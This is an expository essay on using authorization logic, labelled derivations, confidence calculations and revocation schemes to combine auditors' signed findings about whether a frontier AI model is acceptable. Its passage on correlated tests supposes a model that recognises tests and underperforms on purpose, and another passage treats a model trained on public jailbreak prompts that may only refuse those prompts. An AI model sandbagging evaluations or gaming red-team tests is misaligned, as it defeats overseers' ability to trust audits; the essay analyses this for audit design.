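It is useful for V's computer to find this. But V would mislead people if it announced "A says M gives serious help", and it would be unfair to punish A for concealing a result that A didn't know it had. V's records should therefore distinguish what A signed from what follows from it.

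V could also do without closure. Abadi mentions the option of giving "says" no special rules, so that principals say only what they have stated. The long derivation of "M is acceptable" needed closure only to combine C's test result with C's published method. V could instead accept each statement and draw the inference itself. This takes one more premise, because V must declare both that C controls the result and that C controls the method, but the proof then shows that V combined them.

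### What the non-interference theorems guarantee

V also needs to know that an auditor can't affect conclusions V doesn't trust it on. Garg and Pfenning showed that in their logic "A says false" doesn't imply false. If A contradicts itself, it follows that A says every statement, but V doesn't have to believe them. They also proved two non-interference theorems, which give conditions under which adding a statement doesn't change what V can prove.

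The simpler theorem is about principals that the policy never mentions. Suppose a firm X doesn't appear in V's premises, in the signed statements V uses or in the conclusion, and none of these contains a rule that applies to every principal. Then nothing X says can affect whether the conclusion is provable.

In the long derivation, V's eighteen starting lines mention only R, the company, A, B, C and their keys. X could sign a thousand statements about M, including contradictory ones, and V would reach the same conclusion. (V would first have to write out its delegations subject by subject, because Garg and Pfenning left the general "speaks for" out of their logic as a security risk.)

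This theorem doesn't apply if V accepts findings from "any accredited auditor", since that rule covers every principal. It also can't show that C's remark about safeguards is harmless, because V's policy does mention C. For such cases Garg and Pfenning have a more powerful theorem, which uses a map of possible influence. V draws an arrow from one kind of statement to another wherever a rule could lead from the first to the second. Part of V's map looks like this:

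```
C says secure   →  secure  →  acceptable
B says robust-B →  robust-B  →  acceptable
```

To check C's remark, V looks for a path from "C says robust-B" to "acceptable". No arrow leads from the remark to robust-B, because V never agreed to accept C's word on safeguards. The theorem therefore guarantees that the remark doesn't affect whether V can derive "acceptable".

If V had also accepted that the safeguards are not robust, the map would have an arrow from robust-B to false, and false leads to every statement. C's remark could then lead to "acceptable", so the analysis correctly flags the seven-line proof above for V.

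The analysis can also give false alarms. It records each statement's kind but not which model the statement is about, so a finding about N might appear able to affect a conclusion about M. A path therefore shows only that influence is possible, although finding no path proves there is none. A computer can always determine whether a path exists.

In one of Garg and Pfenning's examples, a hospital accepts other hospitals' statements about who is whose physician, and it lets physicians read their patients' records. The theorem shows that another hospital's statement "Alice may read Peter's records" has no effect. But if that hospital says that Alice is Peter's physician, Alice gets the records. When V chooses its question, it should therefore cover every kind of statement that an auditor might make, not just the most obvious one.

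Abadi's non-interference theorem shows that, in his logic, evidence that A has made a statement can't be used, except trivially, as evidence that an unrelated principal has made some other statement. This is because, if A says s, V may reason as if s were true, but only while proving that A, or someone A speaks for, says something.

Suppose a thief steals A's key and signs "C says M's weights are secure". V now has this:

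```
A says (C says secure(M))
```

To derive "C says secure(M)" from this, V would have to use A's statement in a proof of something C says. The restriction forbids this because A doesn't speak for C. V can swap the speakers and derive "C says (A says secure(M))", but V can't combine that with C's authority over secure(M) to conclude that M is secure. The thief can therefore misuse A's authority but not C's.

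### When delegations leak or depend on outsiders

So far, V has treated its delegations as fixed and public. In practice they are stored on somebody's computer, and other people may be able to influence them or learn their contents. The Flow-Limited Authorization Model (FLAM), which Arden and colleagues published in 2015, was the first logic to deal directly with how secrecy and tampering affect trust relationships. *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (Hirsch, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to a more expressive logic called FLAFOL.

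The first example is a leak on a social network. Bob lets only his friends see his photos and his list of friends. When Alice asks for a photo and the site refuses, she learns that she isn't on the list, even though Bob wanted to hide the list from non-friends.

A regulator could leak information in the same way. Suppose R keeps a confidential list of auditors under investigation, and V rejects findings from anyone on it. A company could submit a series of proofs that differ only in which auditor they rely on. Each rejection would reveal that the auditor is under investigation, even if V made every decision correctly.

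FLAFOL attaches a label to each "says". A label can record who may learn a statement and who may influence it. One principal can pass a statement to another only if the sender lets the recipient read statements with that label and the recipient lets the sender influence them.

If R labels its list as confidential, V can't prove at a public label that A is under investigation or that A isn't. V therefore can't publish a decision that depends on the answer, and R has to choose a looser policy. For instance, R could let each auditor learn only its own status. FLAFOL can express this kind of policy.

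Labels can also protect delegations from outside influence. Suppose R's website lets companies suggest auditors, and R's software copies the suggestions straight into the register of accredited auditors. In an ordinary authorization logic, V would see only "R says A is accredited", with no sign that the company had chosen A. With labels, R's software would record the suggestion as low-integrity, meaning that an untrusted source may have influenced it. R would then need an explicit rule to upgrade it:

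```
(R says[low] accredited(A)) and (inspector says[high] inspected(A))
    →  R says[high] accredited(A)
```

V would accept only accreditations with the high label. Hirsch and colleagues give a similar example in which a web application trusts user input only after a program has neutralised any attack code in it.

FLAFOL's non-interference theorem covers both secrecy and influence. If adding a statement lets V prove something it couldn't prove before, the theorem guarantees that a chain of permissions, label changes or rules connects the source of that statement to the conclusion. The theorem also allows for trust that someone adds through extra assumptions, as V does with "controls". Abadi's guarantee does not cover such trust, and it depends on a fixed ordering of principals.

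It also covers trust that appears in only one branch of a proof. In one example, Alice's hospital knows that one of two insurers covers her, but not which. The second insurer has a reinsurance contract with the first, so the first may help decide the bill in either case. The hospital relies on the second insurer's word only in the branch where that insurer covers Alice. Such cases made the theorem hard to state and prove. Hirsch and colleagues checked all their results in 18,384 lines of Coq.

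The theorem is general, but this makes it less precise. R's upgrade rule applies only to auditors who have passed an inspection, but the theorem treats it as a possible channel from all of R's low-integrity statements to all of its high-integrity ones. FLAFOL also doesn't prevent leaks that occur while computers exchange messages to find or check a proof. If V's computer contacts R's investigations office whenever a proof mentions A, an observer might infer from the contact that A is involved.

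No non-interference theorem can protect V from a false finding by an auditor it trusts on that subject. If A misreads M's answer to prompt 17, V's rules deliberately allow A's finding to support the conclusion "M is acceptable". V then approves a dangerous model, even though every statement is correctly attributed and nobody has exceeded their authority. A and B's errors may also be related even if neither auditor influences the other, since both may have used the same flawed questions.

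## Carrying the strength of evidence through a derivation

A gave M forty prompts over two days. Suppose another auditor, F, spends three months on the same question, with the safeguards off and with biologists who try everything they can think of to get a dangerous answer. If neither auditor finds anything, V derives the same line, notfound(help, M), from whichever report it accepts, even though the two records are very different. V's premise about what makes a model acceptable then applies equally in both cases.

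An auditor either says something or doesn't, so "says" can't show how strong the evidence is. V can write minimum standards into its rules, such as accepting only tests that lasted at least a month, but this only sorts findings into adequate and inadequate. Three findings that barely met the standard would lead to the same conclusion as three that far exceeded it. To track the difference, V has to attach a label for strength to each premise and calculate one for the conclusion.

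### Calculating with labels

Database researchers worked out a general way to do this. A database query builds new rows from old ones, much as a derivation builds conclusions from premises. Researchers had separately found ways to calculate how many copies of each new row there should be, how probable it was and which old rows it came from. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) noticed in *Provenance Semirings* that these calculations all had the same form and needed only two operations. The operation "·" combines the labels of premises that a step needs together, and "+" combines the labels of alternative ways to reach the same conclusion.

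The labels and operations have to form a commutative semiring, which means they obey most of the school rules for adding and multiplying, but there is no subtraction. Order doesn't matter, and · distributes over +. Multiplying a label by 0 gives 0, and multiplying it by 1 leaves it unchanged. Green and colleagues showed that labels respect the standard equivalences between queries exactly when they obey these laws. For V, this means that rearranging the steps of a proof doesn't change the label on its conclusion.

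Let a, b, c and f stand for the labels on the findings of A, B, C and F. V needs B's and C's findings, and either A's or F's. The label on acceptable(M) is then:

```
(a + f)·b·c  =  a·b·c + f·b·c
```

Each term on the right is one proof. If A withdraws its finding, V sets a to 0, and the proof that uses F's finding remains.

V can also keep the letters instead of replacing them with values. The resulting polynomial records how the conclusion was derived, which a list of sources doesn't. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results of a query have the same list of sources, rows r and s, but their polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If r turns out to be unreliable, the first result fails because every term contains r, but the second survives because the query can also produce it from s alone.

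V can compute the polynomial once and choose a scale afterwards. It can substitute "true" and "false" for the letters to check whether the conclusion still follows, or substitute numerical weights to find the proof with the lowest total weight. Green and colleagues proved that substituting values at the end gives the same answer as carrying them through every step.

Exponents can make V count the same doubt twice. In the long derivation of acceptable(M), the polynomial is the product of the labels on all eighteen starting lines, with the label on line 10 squared. That line is "key-C speaks for C", and V used it for both C's test result and C's method. If V were 90% sure of the key and simply multiplied, it would get 0.81 for this part instead of 0.9. V can avoid this by using events as labels instead of numbers, as one of the database methods does, and working out the probability only at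 the end. Combining the event "the key is C's" with itself gives the same event, so its probability is still 0.9.

Even with labels, a new statement never undoes an old conclusion. In all the semirings that Green and colleagues use as examples, adding another derivation never lowers a label, so if F later discovers that M does give serious help, the label on acceptable(M) stays the same.

*Weighted Datalog and Levels of Trust* (Bistarelli, Martinelli and Santini) adds labels to RT, a family of role-based delegation languages. In one example, a publisher gives Alice a discount if she is both a preferred customer and a bright student. The signed credentials have scores of 0.6 for her budget, 0.7 for her history as a customer, 0.8 for her marks and 0.9 for her university's accreditation. With the minimum as "·" and the maximum as "+", the discount gets a score of 0.6. These operations also handle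 circular vouching, because repeating the circle never raises a score.

The meaning of the scores is less clear. A score of 0.8 for Alice's marks could mean that someone is 80% sure her marks are high, or certain that they are fairly high. Bistarelli and colleagues allow both kinds of score, and the minimum of a mixture of the two has no clear meaning.

### AI Assurance Levels as labels

V could use ordered levels instead of decimals. One suitable scale for audits of frontier AI companies has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

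| Level | Typical audit | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks on one system, mostly from outside | Any deliberate concealment, since the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and the ability to remove safeguards | Problems in whatever it didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
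| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams that share no dependencies, designed to catch a company that is trying to cheat | Very little, and auditors closely monitor any weak points that remain |

When the scale appeared, only AAL-1 was achievable straight away, and AAL-4 looked possible by late 2027 at the earliest.

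The levels are ordered, but the differences between them aren't defined. AAL-4 isn't necessarily twice as good as AAL-2, so V can take the lowest or highest level but can't sensibly add or average them. A's two-day test doesn't meet even AAL-1, so suppose that A has since spent three weeks testing M and reached AAL-1. F and B are at AAL-2, and C is at AAL-3.

```
(a + f)·b·c  =  min( max(1, 2), 2, 3 )  =  2
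```

V can see from this that more work by C wouldn't raise the result. If F withdrew its finding, the result would drop to 1.

V has to label its own premises too. If it gives them all the top level, they have no effect on the result. That includes the premise that these findings are enough to make M acceptable, which may well be the weakest line in the proof. The result of 2 then means only that each required finding is available from an audit at level 2 or above. That is useful, but a reader could easily take it to mean that V is moderately confident that M is acceptable, which would be evidence laundering.

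The scale is also meant for audits of whole companies, including how they make decisions and how they use models internally. V can apply it to single findings, but three level-2 audits of separate parts don't amount to a level-2 audit of the whole, because nobody has examined how the parts affect each other.

Neumann and Singh illustrate this in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* with an imaginary mental health chatbot for employees. A user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier labels this a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to the crisis. A passing moment of stress ends up as a formal report to the employer, even though all three components could have done well when tested in isolation. The same thing could happen to V if the company connected M to a search tool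 that neither A nor B had tested.

### Zhao's rules for merging records

The Composable Assurance Framework, Zhao's system for merging safety records, is the closest thing to labelled derivation for AI safety. One sample record gives an image classifier a score of 0.85 for accuracy under attack. The record is tied to a digest of the model and a log of the test, and lists the dataset and software version for which the score holds.

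Zhao defines three operations on these records. *Propagation* updates a claim when someone changes the thing it describes. In the case study, a chatbot looks up answers in 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and its developer adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. A weighted average gives the merged collection an accuracy of 0.92. Propagation can also replace one kind of claim with another. For example, when a model is trained on a dataset, a yes-or-no claim about whether the dataset is free of personal information becomes a score for how well the model resists attempts to extract what it memorised.

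*Aggregation* combines claims about components that work in parallel, such as the two voting models whose robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 gave the pair a score of 0.6. Taking the minimum is one option, and Zhao suggests a weighted average if the votes have different weights.

*Dependency* makes one claim valid only if other claims are valid. The chatbot counts as truthful only if its data is accurate and its search component finds the right documents. A claim about the search component's performance is valid only if the component's training finished properly. Dependency resembles V's premise about what makes M acceptable.

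The framework's user has to choose the rules, and a convenient rule can hide a problem. For example, 0.92 is right for someone whose questions are spread evenly over all the documents, but the figure is 0.80 for a customer who asks only about the new ones.

The records don't name who makes each claim, so Zhao's rules can't account for who is trusted on what. If C, whom V trusts only on security, supplied a score for M's safeguards, the framework would merge it like any other. The paper suggests adding signed expert reviews and mentions "weighted trust" as one possible way to settle conflicts, but doesn't explain how to set the weights. V would need authorization logic to decide which records to admit, and rules like Zhao's to combine their values.

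### Why the minimum is not cautious

If the numbers are probabilities and every claim has to hold, the minimum is the highest possible probability that they all hold. Taking the minimum is therefore the most optimistic choice, even though it sounds cautious because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

Suppose V needs ten claims to be true and is 95% sure of each. The minimum of the ten confidences is 0.95, which equals the probability that all ten claims hold only if they always fail together. If the claims are independent, that probability is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. It could be as low as 0.50 if no two claims are ever false together, because the ten 5% chances of failure then add up.

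V can find a minimum confidence in the conclusion by adding up its doubts about the claims it starts from. If V has a 5% doubt about each of ten claims, the chance that at least one is false is at most 50%, however the claims are related. To be at least 95% sure of the conclusion, V would need to be 99.5% sure of each of the ten. With the same doubt about each claim, a longer proof gives a lower minimum. If V were 99% sure of each of its eighteen starting lines, its minimum confidence in the conclusion would be only 82%.

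The two voting models have the same problem. Suppose each model's score is the fraction of attacked images it classifies correctly, and the pair counts as correct only when both models are. The pair could then score as little as 0.4, if no image fools both models.

The minimum can still be used with AALs. If the lowest level is 2, every finding came from an audit at level 2 or above. The mistake is to treat the minimum as the probability that the conclusion is true.

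### When two tests miss the same thing

In the ten-claim example, it helps V if the claims tend to fail together, but when V relies on two tests to catch the same danger, it hurts V if the tests tend to fail together.

Suppose V thinks there is a 30% chance that M has a dangerous capability. Each of two tests would miss the capability 20% of the time, and neither ever gives a false alarm. Both tests come back clean. If m is the chance that both tests would miss a capability that M really has, the remaining probability of danger is:

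```
0.3m / (0.3m + 0.7)
```

V knows how often each test misses, but m also depends on how the tests are related.

| Relation between the tests | Chance that both miss (m) | Probability of danger after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 1.7% |
| Partly shared blind spot | 11.1% | 4.5% |
| In effect the same test | 20% | 7.9% |

In the middle row, the tests miss together 10% of the time because of a common cause, which might be that M recognises both tests and underperforms on purpose. In the other 90% of cases, each test misses independently one time in nine, so each still misses 20% overall.

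If V treats the tests as independent when they are really one test, it underestimates the danger by a factor of more than four. More tests of the same kind don't help much, because with the shared blind spot in the middle row, the probability never falls below 4.1%, however many clean results V collects. A third test that misses just as often, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 0.9%. V should therefore prefer one auditor with a different method to several more with the same one.

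It isn't enough for the auditors to work separately, because they may still make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Engineers had hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, so that a critical system could run several and take a vote. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but on 1,255 inputs at least two failed together, far more often than independence would predict. Some parts of the problem were hard, and several students got them wrong without copying each other.

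AI auditors often share more than a specification, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it appears. The verdicts of the nine AI judges, for example, were worth about two independent votes. Evaluators also share software. Apollo Research and METR, which both test frontier models, have adopted Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. This makes their results easier to compare and reproduce, but a scoring bug in Inspect could affect both organisations' results.

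Access is another shared dependency. If the company gives ten auditors the wrong model, all ten will be wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how often frontier-model auditors miss the same capability, so V has to guess which row of the table applies. It can guess better if each finding records where the questions, software, graders and access came from.

### Confidence as the chance that a proof exists

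When findings record what they depend on, V can include the dependencies they share in the calculation. Maurer's *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (1996) gives a way to do this. It addresses how Alice can tell whether a public key belongs to Bob when the people vouching for it are only partly trustworthy.

Maurer keeps the yes-or-no rules but gives each premise a probability of being available. For every combination of available premises, the ordinary rules determine whether the conclusion follows. The confidence value is the total probability of the combinations in which it does.

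Suppose V relies on auditors A and F only because R accredited both of them. V is 90% confident in R and 80% confident in each auditor's finding, and either finding would be enough. Under Maurer's definition, R and at least one auditor must be right, which gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.864. If V instead treats the two chains as independent, the result is too high. Each chain has a confidence of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the chance that at least one works comes out as 1 − 0.28², or about 0.92. The true figure can't exceed 0.9, because both chains fail if R is wrong.

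Maurer argues against the simpler approach of giving each rule its own formula for confidence, because the answer can then depend on the order in which the computer applies the rules, and circular vouching can raise confidence without justification. He insists that all the numbers must be probabilities in a single random experiment, since otherwise they have no clear meaning.

A computer can easily handle the 262,144 combinations that eighteen premises produce, but each further premise doubles the number and adds computing time. The method also can't detect connections that the premises leave out. If A and F belong to the same organisation, for example, V has to supply the correlation itself.

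Low confidence also doesn't mean that the conclusion is probably false. Maurer calls a statement "invalid" if Alice can't derive it, meaning only that she has no evidence for it. If V's confidence in acceptable(M) is 0.1, there is a 10% chance that V's evidence supports the conclusion, which doesn't imply a 90% chance that M is dangerous.

*Confidence Valuation in a Public-Key Infrastructure Based on Uncertain Evidence* (Kohlas and Maurer, 2000) describes a flaw in PGP, a popular program for encrypting and signing email that took the simpler approach. PGP 2.6.2 accepted a key if one fully trusted key or two marginally trusted keys had signed it. If Alice trusted Carol only marginally, Carol could still get Alice's PGP to accept any key by signing it with two keys of her own.

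In another of their examples, two chains, each of two people, vouch for Bob's key. If Alice fully trusts the people nearest to her and marginally trusts the others, PGP accepts the key. If she swaps the two trust levels, PGP rejects it, even though the number of people at each level is unchanged and the same groups could deceive her. This happens because PGP decides at each step whether a key is valid and discards the strength of the evidence. V would make the same mistake if it reduced every intermediate conclusion to "accepted" or "not accepted" without keeping the underlying labels.

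### Counting independent routes

Even if V doesn't know how likely an auditor is to be right, it can still count how many people would have to be wrong for the conclusion to lose its support.

*Path Independence for Authentication in Large-Scale Systems* (Reiter and Stubblebine, 1997) studies this question for paths of keys in which each key certifies the next. It proposes two measures. One is the number of *disjoint* paths, which have no intermediate key in common. The other is *connectivity*, the smallest number of keys whose removal would break every path.

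In the audit setting, suppose V has three proofs that M is acceptable. One relies on A and B, one on B and C, and one on A and C. Each pair of proofs shares an auditor, so no two are disjoint. But no auditor appears in all three, so if any one auditor is wrong, one proof still holds, and the connectivity is two. If R had accredited all three auditors and V had no other reason to trust them, the connectivity would be one, because all three proofs would depend on R.

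Finding the largest set of disjoint paths is computationally hard once paths can be moderately long, and so is finding the maximum connectivity. Reiter and Stubblebine therefore approximate the set of disjoint paths with methods that may miss some but never report more than exist. This suits V, for which underestimating support is better than overestimating it. They also built a web service, PathServer, which searched for such paths between PGP keys and handled over 2,000 requests in about four months.

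Like thresholds, these measures can't detect that two keys belong to close friends, so Reiter and Stubblebine leave it to users to discard suspicious paths. Kohlas and Maurer object that one person could create any number of keys and get any result they like. A later paper by Reiter and Stubblebine, *Authentication Metric Analysis and Design* (1999), adds that extra paths may not help if certificates are ambiguous. V already met this problem when two auditors used "robust" to mean different things.

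### Opinions that allow for ignorance

A probability of 0.5 can mean that V has strong evidence on both sides or that it has no evidence. Subjective logic distinguishes these cases. Jøsang's slides for *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains* define an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1, representing belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Someone with no evidence has the opinion (0, 0, 1).

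*An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Certification Chains*, also by Jøsang, requires that the statement itself be either true or false, with only people's belief in it coming in degrees. This rules out the confusion over Alice's marks. A suitable statement would be "Alice's marks are above 90%" rather than "Alice's marks are high".

An auditor can convert test results into an opinion. In the usual version, r favourable and s unfavourable observations give:

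```
belief       =  r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief    =  s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty  =  2 / (r + s + 2)
```

For the statement "M will give no serious help on the next prompt like these", A's forty clean results yield a belief of 0.952, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.048.

V then has to allow for its doubts about A. If V's own opinion of A is (0.9, 0, 0.1), the rule for passing on an opinion multiplies A's belief by 0.9, and V ends up with (0.857, 0, 0.143). The lost belief becomes uncertainty. Even if V were sure that A was unreliable, it would conclude only that it knew nothing about M, not that M was dangerous. This is sensible because an incompetent auditor's clean result isn't evidence of danger.

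Subjective logic has separate rules for merging opinions from independent and dependent sources. Suppose F also runs forty prompts and finds no serious help. If F's prompts are new, V adds up the observations, and eighty clean results give a belief of 0.976. If F reran A's prompts, V averages the two opinions instead, and belief stays at 0.952. V can avoid double counting only if it knows which rule to use. Jøsang advises passing on only first-hand trust. If B's opinion of M includes A's without V knowing, V will count A's evidence twice.

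Unlike the semiring labels, an opinion can take account of unfavourable evidence, but the result may not be what V wants. Suppose M gives serious help on one of F's forty new prompts. Of the eighty observations, 79 are now favourable and one is unfavourable, so V's belief is 79/82, or 0.963, up from 0.952 before F's tests. That increase is reasonable for predicting M's response to the next prompt. But if V had carelessly written the statement as "M cannot give serious help", the calculation would have raised V's belief in it even though F's discovery had disproved it.

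### The dispute over numerical confidence

In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed a dozen proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They found little evidence that any of them would produce trustworthy results in practice. Their proposers mostly offered an example with a plausible-looking result. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also produce implausible results, and concluded that the methods needed much more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

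The methods in this section are open to the same objection. The calculation for two clean tests depends on a 30% prior that V made up. With a prior of 60%, two independent clean results would leave a 5.7% chance of danger instead of 1.7%. If V's limit for approval were 2%, the choice of prior would determine whether V approved.

It is also unclear where a figure such as "80% confidence in auditor A" should come from. According to Kohlas and Maurer, Reiter and Stubblebine wanted such numbers to reflect frequencies, such as those of good and bad past experiences. Kohlas and Maurer disagree, arguing that 80% trust in a person can express a degree of belief and needn't mean that the person misbehaves 20% of the time. A degree of belief is meaningful, but V can't check it. Frequencies would be better if V had them, but few audits of frontier models have had a known right answer to compare with.

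Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed an approach to safety arguments called Assurance 2.0, still see a use for numbers. They want people to estimate confidence only after establishing that an argument is logically sound, with every premise adequately supported, so that a high score can't compensate for a gap in the reasoning. This addresses part of the criticism, because some implausible results come from applying a formula to an unsound argument. V still needs another way to decide whether 0.864 is high enough.

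Comparisons are more robust than the numbers themselves. Whether the prior is 30% or 60%, two tests with a shared blind spot leave more risk than two independent ones, and a third test with a different method helps more than a third of the same kind. V can use these comparisons to decide which tests to commission next, even if it wouldn't approve a model because a number crossed a threshold. It can also publish the polynomial without substituting values for the variables. An insurer who trusts C's work less than V does could then put in its own value for C and see how much support remains for the conclusion.

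## Findings that expire, are withdrawn or are contradicted

B discovers that the company trained M on a public collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), and that most of B's attacks came from the same collection. M may have learned to refuse those prompts without getting better at refusing new ones, so B withdraws its finding. But V's computer still derives "M is acceptable", because B's old signature is still valid and V has no rule for withdrawals.

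The logics described so far are *monotonic*, meaning a new statement can add conclusions but never remove one, so unfavorable information has an effect only if a rule checks for it. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi) gives an example from conference paper-review software. One policy lets reviewers read a paper's scores once they have submitted their own review. Another also requires that they have no conflict of interest. If the chair learns of a conflict after the review is submitted, the first policy still lets that reviewer read the scores.

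### What should fall when B withdraws

B's finding was line 4 of the long derivation. Without it, lines 28, 29 and 34 ("M is acceptable") fail. The other lines still hold, so the laboratory key speaks for B, A's finding of no serious help remains, and V can still derive that M's weights are secure against ordinary criminals.

Other evidence might still make M acceptable. Suppose another auditor, G, tested the safeguards with attacks it wrote after M's training ended, and V accepts either auditor's result. The label on the conclusion is then a·(b + g)·c, and setting b to 0 leaves a·g·c. If G had reused B's attacks, V would have to set g to 0 too.

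Deleting line 4, the finding that M's safeguards stopped at least 95% of B's attacks, may not be enough, because that finding is still true. B's discovery undermines V's premise in line 18 that such a result is good enough. If the company later proved the same count another way, such as by rerunning the attacks in an enclave, "M is acceptable" would follow again. V should therefore also change line 18 to require attacks that M has not seen.

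A buyer who received only "V says M is acceptable", without the proof, can't do any of this, so V has to tell the buyer if its conclusion changes.

### How V might hear about it

Issuers of public-key certificates have the same problem when someone steals a key or an employee leaves. They have several ways to deal with it, and each can fail.

V can apply an expiry date without hearing from B again. But if B's finding runs until September and B withdraws it in May, V may rely on it for four more months unless it learns of the withdrawal.

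With a revocation list, the issuer regularly signs a list of every unexpired certificate it has withdrawn, and V checks the latest list. If B publishes its list weekly, a finding that B withdraws on Monday can look valid until the following Sunday. Li and Feigenbaum write in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation* that the standard requires only that a revoked certificate appear on one list after it expires, so if V rarely downloads lists, it might never learn of a withdrawal.

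V could instead check the finding's status with B's server each time it makes a decision. The answer is short and current, but the server may not reply. If V then assumes the finding is still valid, anyone who can block the reply can make V keep accepting a withdrawn finding. If V rejects the finding whenever it gets no reply, a fault at B stops every decision that depends on B's work. Li and Xia want organisations to decide in advance what happens when a status service is down.

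B could also send a notice to everyone who has registered an interest in the finding, but if the notice gets lost, V keeps accepting the finding. Attaching the notice to the document isn't safe either. An IETF draft on OpenPGP warns that anyone who can tamper with a certificate can strip out the revocation, leaving a certificate that looks valid. The company could do this, since it delivers B's finding to V.

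In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Rivest proposed replacing the lists with recently issued certificates. He argued that whoever relies on a certificate bears the risk and should decide how recent it has to be. V might tell the company that findings must be no more than a week old, and the company would then ask B to sign again. B would refuse if it had withdrawn its finding.

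Rivest also suggested that a certificate could be guaranteed until one date, probably good until a later one, and expired after that. V could accept a "probable" finding for a limited release of M but require a guaranteed one for a public release.

Renewal of an audit finding is ambiguous because B can sign a new copy in a second, but repeating the test takes weeks. A copy signed today means that B knows of no reason to withdraw the finding, not that B has tested M again, so the record needs separate dates for the test and the renewal. Automatic renewal would mean even less, because B's server could keep signing when nobody at B was paying attention. If B went out of business, its finding would lapse even though nobody had found anything wrong with it.

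Researchers disagree about who should decide how recent is recent enough. According to Li and Feigenbaum, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) replied to Rivest in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"* that in online shopping the merchant risks more than the customer, whose liability for card fraud is limited. Li and Feigenbaum mostly side with Rivest, but add that an insurer who takes over the risk can set the requirement and demand proof that the customer followed it before paying a claim. Neither case fits V very well, because if V relies on a withdrawn finding and M then helps someone make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in V's rules.

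### Making silence harmless

Li and Feigenbaum trace the difficulty to a hidden "not". To accept B's finding, V has to establish that B has *not* revoked it, and for that V needs complete and current information about revocations. They propose reading every certificate as a dated statement of belief:

```
At time t0, B believes s to be true from t1 to t2
```

Nothing that happens later can make this false, even if B changes its mind. They call t0 the *fresh time*. If V gets proof that B still stood by the finding at a later date, the fresh time moves forward to that date. V accepts the finding on day t if

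```
t1 ≤ t ≤ t2    and    fresh time ≥ t − d
```

where d is the oldest news V will tolerate.

Suppose B's finding is valid from 12 March to 12 September, d is seven days, and V is deciding on 1 June, so V needs confirmation from B dated 25 May or later. If the company hides every revocation list issued after 20 May, V rejects the finding. Missing information can lead V to reject a good finding, but not to accept a bad one.

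The company can still use a withdrawn finding for a short time. If B published a list on 26 May and withdrew its finding the next day, the company could use the 26 May list until 2 June. V can shorten this period by choosing a smaller d, which requires more frequent checks, but d can't usefully be shorter than the time between B's lists.

A revocation list works here because it is complete, so it reconfirms every certificate that isn't on it. A separate notice only reports what no longer holds, so if it is lost, V keeps believing claims it should have dropped. Li and Feigenbaum admit that one of their rules is odd, because it treats B as having always believed whatever B believes now. That is false of people in general, but it does no harm in this use. Their logic also can't express disbelief, so V can conclude that B no longer vouches for M's safeguards, but not that B now thinks they are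 weak.

They also advise against putting certificates on hold. If R suspends A during an investigation and then reinstates it, anyone who wants to know whether V should have trusted A on a given day needs the whole history. R should cancel the accreditation and, if A is cleared, issue a new one.

### Dates and current facts in the rules

Grey, a system that let people open doors with phones instead of keys, kept dates out of its logic. If Bob let Alice into his office for January, the logic recorded only that Bob says Alice may enter, and the door checked the dates separately. DeYoung, Garg and Pfenning objected in *An Authorization Logic with Explicit Time* (2008) that people could then build proofs that looked correct but relied on expired permissions. Their logic writes s @ I for "s holds throughout the interval I". Alice can then prove that she may enter at any moment in January, but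 she can't prove it for any other time.

V's decision to trust B about M's safeguards, line 16, would change like this:

```
Before:  (B says robust-B(M)) → robust-B(M)
After:   ((B says robust-B(M)) → robust-B(M)) @ [12 March, 12 September]
```

The conclusion holds only when all its premises do. If V accepts A's finding from 9 March to 9 September and C's from 1 April to 30 June, V can derive "M is acceptable" only for dates from 1 April to 30 June.

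The logic also separates the period during which someone stands by a statement from the time the statement is about. Throughout 2007, Bob can have a policy that Alice may enter between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Similarly, a finding that B stands by until September may concern only how M behaved on 10 March. To apply the finding to M's later behaviour, V also needs the premise that M has not changed since.

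V might not need a new proof checker for this. DeYoung and colleagues proved that if dates only limit when certificates are valid, it is safe to check the proof without the dates and then check that every certificate is valid at the time of the decision. This method is slightly too strict, because an expired finding that the proof includes but doesn't need will still cause a rejection.

BL, the logic in *Stateful Authorization Logic*, adds facts that the computer looks up instead of proving. With the requirements about A and C left out, V's line 18 might become:

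```
( acceptable(D)  if  deployed(D),
                     current(f, T),
                     B says robust-B(D),
                     T' = T + 90 days )    @ [T, T']
```

Here D is the digest of the tested system and f is B's finding. V's computer looks up deployed(D), which means the company is now serving the system with digest D to customers. It also looks up current(f, T), which means V's register shows that B signed f at time T and has not withdrawn it. If the company replaces that system in July, the first lookup fails and the conclusion no longer follows, although nobody has withdrawn anything. The logic remains monotonic because each proof is relative to the facts V looked up.

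BL checks such facts at a single moment, normally the moment of access. Otherwise someone could write a policy that grants access now if a file stays unclassified for the next five minutes, which no computer could enforce. Because of this restriction, V can't look up whether M's system prompt stayed the same throughout April, and would need a signed statement from someone who monitored it.

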